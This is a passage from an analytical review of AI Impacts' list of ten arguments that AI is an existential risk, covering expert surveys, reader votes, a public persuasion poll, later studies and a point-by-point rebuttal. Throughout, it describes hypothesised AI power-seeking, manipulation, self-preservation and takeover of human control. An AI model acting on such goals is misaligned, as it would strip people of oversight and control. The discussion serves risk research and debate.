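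The 5% comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and the wiki entry includes a chart of 800 responses to it. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Grace and colleagues put three versions of the extinction question to different random groups:

| Probability requested | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
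| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Grace and Young don't explain the 0.4%, but none of these medians comes close to it.

The 10% is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Mentioning a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. People's preference for round numbers such as 5 and 10 may also matter, because it means a small shift in opinion can double the median.

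The list's counterargument is that most of these groups haven't demonstrated any forecasting skill, and none has shown it for speculative events more than five years away. Grace and colleagues make a similar point about their own respondents, whose answers depended heavily on wording. The respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same. In another study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning.

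AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that someone who means a tiny probability would probably enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The 5% is therefore unlikely to mean just "almost never", though the reply can't show that the estimate is accurate.

Another objection is that the survey favours the existential-risk view. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part for this reason. If many sceptics did the same, the respondents would be more worried than researchers in general. But AI Impacts points out that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who answered any questions finished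 the survey. The strongest evidence against this kind of bias is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the subject. So people already worried about AI are unlikely to have produced the result, although the questions may still have led respondents to take extinction more seriously than they otherwise would.

A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that most of them aren't concerned about this threat. But a researcher could, without contradiction, give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening.

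No newer survey seems to have replaced the one from 2023. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, and Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). They still don't seem to be out, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) continues to rely on the 2023 figures. Other recent surveys ask different questions:

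- In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of people within five years, which is far less than extinction.
- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy and doesn't give a probability.

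Individual experts have also become more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

One LessWrong reader distrusted expert opinion because, five years earlier, one could have argued that nearly all experts dismissed the risk. That seems wrong, since the median probability that surveyed experts gave to an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016. Another reader made the better objection that experts must have been persuaded by something other than expert opinion. They presumably relied on arguments like the other nine, so a reader who has already weighed those shouldn't count expert opinion as a tenth independent reason. It is more useful as a check on one's own judgement.

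### How the ten relate

AI Impacts warns that the arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some use different concepts to describe the same catastrophe. The table groups the arguments by what causes the harm, though AI Impacts doesn't sort them into groups itself.

| Source of harm | Argument | What the entry concludes |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Competent non-aligned agents | AIs will control the future and direct it against human interests |
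| AI systems | Second species argument | AI will dominate humans |
| AI systems | Powerful black boxes | Harm may be catastrophic |
| People using AI | Human non-alignment | The outcome may be catastrophic by most people's values |
| People using AI | Catastrophic tools | AI development poses an existential risk |
| Competition and pace | Loss of control via inferiority | The future will probably be bad for humans |
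| Competition and pace | Loss of control via speed | The future is likely to be bad for humans |
| Competition and pace | Multi-agent dynamics | Competition will become more intense |
| Not specified | Large impacts | Large risks become more likely |
| Not specified | Expert opinion | Experts often give a substantial probability |

Loss of control via inferiority is the hardest argument to place. It is under competition because commercial pressure drives the handover of control, but the version with manipulative AI would belong under AI systems.

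Only the four arguments about losing control conclude that a bad outcome, or at least AI dominance, is likely. Human non-alignment and catastrophic tools describe how an existential catastrophe could happen, but don't give a probability. Black boxes, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts show at most that AI raises the risk by some unknown amount. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses the term "existential risk factors" for things like this, which make other sources of existential risk more likely to cause a catastrophe. One reader of the AI Impacts blog complained that the list doesn't separate "possible" from "likely", and often voted against arguments, assuming they were about what is likely.

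The overlap between the arguments greatly affects the total risk. Suppose a reader gives each of the ten arguments a 5% chance of describing a catastrophe that happens. If the ten catastrophes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten arguments describe the same event, it is 5%. If there are three independent events, one for each source of harm in the table, it is about 14%. Since the arguments from large impacts and expert opinion don't describe any particular event, even a reader who considers the other eight independent should arrive at about 34%.

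Two arguments for the same event can still make a stronger case than one. The competent non-aligned agents and second species arguments plausibly describe the same takeover, but the former relies on claims about the goals of AI systems and the latter on how humans came to dominate animals, so a reader who doubts one may accept the other. It is hard to say how much an additional argument should strengthen the case, because the arguments aren't independent as evidence, as one LessWrong commenter noted.

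Academic reviews have covered fewer arguments in more depth. *Artificial intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) reviews two: that advanced AI systems will seek power, and that human-level AI will quickly lead to far more capable systems. The first is close to the list's argument about competent non-aligned agents, while the second has no separate entry in the list. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three sceptical arguments, including the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The list gives each of the six arguments here one or two counterarguments, mostly a sentence or two long, so a sceptical reader will probably get more from these reviews.

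Another reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that a taxonomy is valid only if people can use it, and asked how the types of risk differ in what would reduce them. The objection is slightly unfair, because the list collects reasons for believing in a danger, but the question is a good one. Making AI systems reliably do what their developers want would help against both competent non-aligned agents and a dominant second species, which is a practical reason to treat those two as one risk. It wouldn't stop someone from using an obedient system to build a weapon, and it could make human non-alignment worse, because obedient AI is more useful to a would-be dictator than unreliable AI.

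The two arguments about people using AI also support opposite policies on access. Restricting access to powerful AI reduces the number of people who could build a catastrophic tool, but gives those who keep access a larger advantage over everyone else. On competition, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* argues that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies may not be enough, and that it might be easier to change the structure in which they interact. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees call for a similar approach, with an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. These tools would help most with the speed argument and the race between developers, and would also give people more time to work on non-aligned agents and black boxes. They would do much less about a group that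 already has AI powerful enough to impose its own values.

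## How the list has been tested and used since August 2024

### The reader votes

The blog version of the list included polls on the ten arguments, and a copy on LessWrong had a similar vote in its comments. Both asked readers whether they found each argument compelling and offered four answers. Grace and Young also posted a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum and sent its readers to the LessWrong vote.

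The argument from expert opinion came last in the LessWrong vote. This surprised one reader, who thought it looked obviously good. Another disliked it for much the same reason as the list's own counterargument, that being good at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting. A third objected that expert opinion gives people nothing to work with, such as help in deciding which mathematics an alignment researcher should do. That is a good reason to want other arguments as well, but it has no bearing on whether expert opinion is evidence. A vote on which arguments are "compelling" doesn't separate these two complaints.

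One LessWrong reader wanted to answer with numbers, since all ten arguments seemed concerning but on very different scales. The reader suggested asking whether each argument alone would raise the probability of catastrophe to 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% or 90%, or not at all. Another replied that changes in probability are hard to compare between people, since an argument that doubles the odds moves someone from 50% to about 67%, but someone already at 99% only to 99.5%. The first reader had meant the simpler question of what probability people would give if they had only ever seen that one argument. This is a better question than the one in the vote, though it requires people to forget the other nine arguments.

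The AI Impacts blog reader who wanted "possible" separated from "likely" said that most disputes they hear are about whether the risk is below 20% or above 50%. The reader argued that the difference matters in practice, because a credible but unlikely threat is worth working hard on, while a near certainty might justify drastic measures. Someone could find an argument compelling in either case, so the votes don't show how worried the voters are.

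Some readers objected to the contents of the list. One was worried about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained that worry, and voted for "you're not done finding arguments". When asked what was missing, the reader suggested, among other things, AI persuasive enough to take over institutions and AI that improves itself. The complaint is partly right, because self-improvement has no entry of its own, though the page on the inferiority argument already covers manipulation.

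Another reader of Grace and Young found the selected counterarguments "consistently bad" and offered replacements, including two about multi-agent dynamics. The first was that a few similar companies in a single state have most of the influence over AI, so competition is unlikely to be intense or to last. This argument is weaker now, because employees of the leading companies describe the competitive pressure as intense. The second was that AI makes agreements easier to enforce. Software that spots trucks in satellite images could help detect violations of a nuclear treaty, and an artificial inspector with an open design could watch a weapons programme and report only violations. Rivals would still have to agree to the inspections, but this argument is more useful than the list's own counterargument, which is only that AI's effect on competition is unclear.

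### The public poll

The votes came from people who already read about AI risk. Grace and Young had also tried the arguments on the American public, at first to see whether the ones they found weakest would fail with other people too. The results confused them, and they eventually ran four rounds with around 570 people, 500 of them in the main round, recruited through the survey service Positly. They reported the results on 4 September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which calls the poll "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

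Each participant went through the same steps:

1. Give a p(doom), here the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, causes human extinction or substantial disempowerment.
2. Read one of eleven arguments: the ten on the list, or a control argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The introduction to the control argument also presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity.
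3. Say whether the argument was understandable, comment on it, and rate how compelling it was from 1 to 5.
4. Give a p(doom) again.

Before reading anything, participants gave an average p(doom) of 24%, with a median of 11%. These figures depend partly on the answer format, since participants who chose from buttons gave substantially lower probabilities than those who typed a number or used a slider. Young thinks the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agrees. One LessWrong reader said they wouldn't have known how to answer, because "substantially disempowered" could describe outcomes that don't seem especially bad, but putting it next to extinction suggests something terrible.

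Sliders also made people change their answers more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Some of the recorded changes of mind are therefore probably imprecise use of the slider.

#### What happened with counterarguments

In the first round, each argument had its counterarguments underneath, as it does on the wiki. Participants often said they found the argument fairly compelling and then lowered their p(doom). Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from the second and fourth rounds, and p(doom) answers in those rounds rose overall.

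If everyone who moved was equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about 1% of the time (by a sign test), so the fall is probably real. It is less certain that the counterarguments caused it, because participants were not randomly assigned to see them, and something else could have differed between the rounds. A single round that randomly showed counterarguments to half the participants would settle this fairly easily.

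If the counterarguments were responsible, the list as published may make the average member of the public less worried. This isn't necessarily a failure, because AI Impacts says it aims to organise the considerations, and someone who starts at 24% may have good reason to lower their estimate. But one commenter on the AI Impacts blog found it embarrassing that adding counterarguments could reverse the effect so dramatically, and suggested following each one with a reply. If people were reacting simply to there being a counterargument, a reply might cancel that reaction and leave the effect of the argument itself.

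#### The main round

Without counterarguments, 20% of participants in the main round (roughly 100 people) raised their p(doom), 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. A sign test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.06 or 0.07, depending on the exact method. Leaving out the control argument, the average p(doom) rose by about 1.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that reading an argument makes people more worried, and if the effect is real, it is small.

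AI Impacts also ranked the arguments by how much they raised p(doom):

| Position | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Top | Human non-alignment, catastrophic tools, loss of control via speed |
| Middle | Second species, competent non-aligned agents, loss of control via inferiority |
| Near the bottom | Powerful black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics, the control argument |
| Last | Expert opinion |

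AI Impacts describes the top three arguments as being about normal human processes getting out of hand, and the middle three as being about bad new agents. The poll is too small to establish whether the public worries more about people with AI than about AI itself. If respondents were split evenly, about 45 read each argument, and only about 16 of those would have changed their answer. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, an invented but plausible figure, the average change for one argument would have a standard error of 10/√45, or about 1.5 points, which is more than the average rise in the whole round. Two arguments would have to differ by about 4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

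The ranking may still not be entirely random. Grace and Young considered black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and the control argument the worst of the eleven, and all four ranked in the bottom five. If the order were random, this would happen about 1.5% of the time. The calculation assumes they chose those four before seeing the results, but AI Impacts doesn't say whether they did.

The most awkward result was for the control argument, which was third worst at raising p(doom) but third best on the "compelling" rating. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5 on that rating. AI Impacts took these results as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. A LessWrong reader suggested that people may have rated the control highly because it is a good argument that AI will contribute to music production. This seems right, and it means that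 the "compelling" ratings can't be trusted for the other ten arguments either. The changes in p(doom) are a better measure, but still an imperfect one. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

Expert opinion may have come last because the version in the poll gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. At least half the participants had started at 11% or more, so moving towards the experts' figure would usually have meant lowering their estimate. Several commenters suggested this explanation, and one on the AI Impacts blog added that people probably state a higher p(doom) than they believe, since the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a one in nine chance of extinction.

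If this explanation is correct, these participants took expert opinion seriously and found it less alarming than their own earlier answers, and people who started below 5% should have moved up. Anyone could check this, because AI Impacts has published the data. Another LessWrong reader proposed quoting named experts with more extreme views, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, with the prominent sceptic Yann LeCun as the opposite case.

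### Two later studies of persuasion

The public may have been the wrong audience for a few numbered premises. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested longer texts on people who work with AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

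Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. One was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Another was Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and a third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, served as a baseline.

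Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but neither this change nor the differences between passages were statistically significant. They liked Russell's passage best. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist change, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. That may be true, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It doesn't show that the choice of argument is unimportant.

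Of the experts who took part, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety, and they would be both familiar with the ideas and worried about AI.

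Of the participants, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. Someone who believes this will reject the first premise of the argument from competent non-aligned agents, so the later premises won't persuade them. The arguments from human non-alignment and catastrophic tools work just as well if AI is only a tool, so it may be better to start with those for such a reader.

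A live event seems to have had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

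The median p(doom) went from 50% to 70%. This sounds like a huge shift, but participants chose from seven ranges, and the median only moved from one range (40–60%) to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. The less people had known about the subject beforehand, the more they tended to move:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
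|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The expert figure rests on two people who changed their minds, so it means very little. The general pattern is more solid. All the groups started from similar estimates, so the pattern can't be explained by the better-informed having less room to rise.

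The study had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI may kill everyone might feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with that title. Their starting median was 50%, compared with 11% in the public poll, although the Harvard question also told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

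Counterarguments came up at Harvard too, but the audience still became more worried, possibly because Soares could answer them on the spot, whereas nobody answered the ones in the 2024 poll. This fits the suggestion that the list should have a reply under each counterargument. A LessWrong reader with some knowledge of the psychology of argument had expected back-and-forth discussion to make a big difference. But the two studies differ in so many other ways, including the audience, the length and the speaker, that neither idea has had a proper test.

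### A reply to all ten arguments

The fullest published response to the list is *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a LessWrong post by an AI researcher and self-described "mild-AI-worrier". It goes through the summaries premise by premise. The author accepts that sufficiently powerful AI could be an existential risk, but thinks this is far enough away that work on both capabilities and safety should continue.

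The author fully agrees with only one argument, human non-alignment. The author considers competent non-aligned agents the core of the case and agrees with that argument in principle, but objects that AI systems "only" need to be as aligned as they are powerful. A chatbot that can't take actions is harmless however bad its goals are. This framing is helpful because it shifts the question from whether developers will ever solve alignment to whether alignment keeps up with capabilities, though it is reassuring only while alignment does keep up.

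On the inferiority argument, the post questions whether humans control the future even now, since humanity has conflicting incentives and nobody in charge. A commenter agreed with this description but argued that competition would still move decisions to AI, because shareholders would trust an AI adviser more each time it proved a chief executive wrong.

The author groups together the arguments from catastrophic tools, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts because all three are about AI amplifying bad things people already do. The author objects that the same reasoning would count against electricity or technological progress in general, and that if humanity can't handle a superweapon discovered with AI, it probably couldn't handle one discovered without it. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI speeds up discovery, but a weaker one to the claim that it widens access.

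The weak point of *Ten counter-arguments* is the "for now" in its title. One commenter asked whether the "foreseeable future" meant 3 years or 1,000, and noted that few people had heard of large language models six years earlier. The author replied that people could have made the same case for a pause in the 1950s, and would have been wrong. METR's 2026 review of misalignment risk at Anthropic suggests that the author's judgement has held up so far, but the author doesn't say in the post what would change their mind.

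### Citations and upkeep

The list seems to have had very little use outside these forums. Few if any papers, courses or reference works cite it, and the nearest examples are uses of other work by the same people. The *Threat 1* page of a law course on Open Casebook recommends Grace's 2022 essay on counterarguments, with a note suggesting that it become required reading. Field cites AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, and Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from that survey. AI Impacts' own record of citations of its work (AI Impacts 2016) was last updated in January 2024, before the list was published, so it doesn't cover the list.

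The list has also changed little since August 2024. Young's last edit, on 15 August, restored a chart of survey responses that had been replaced by a picture of a machine learning conference. In September, Grace made small changes, mostly to wording, to the argument page on competent non-aligned agents and two related pages. The wiki's feed of recent changes, as of 11 May 2026, shows no later edits to the list or its argument pages. It shows only three later changes anywhere on the wiki, two in December 2024 and one in July 2025. One of these added notes for anyone who might later update a page on AI capabilities.

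Most of the premises are general enough to hold up without updates, but the supporting details become outdated more easily. The black boxes entry still describes how people build "AI systems developed in 2024", and the expert opinion entry relies on a 2023 survey. The speed entry still includes the doubt that AI will bring very rapid changes, without mentioning how fast AI research has moved since the list was published.
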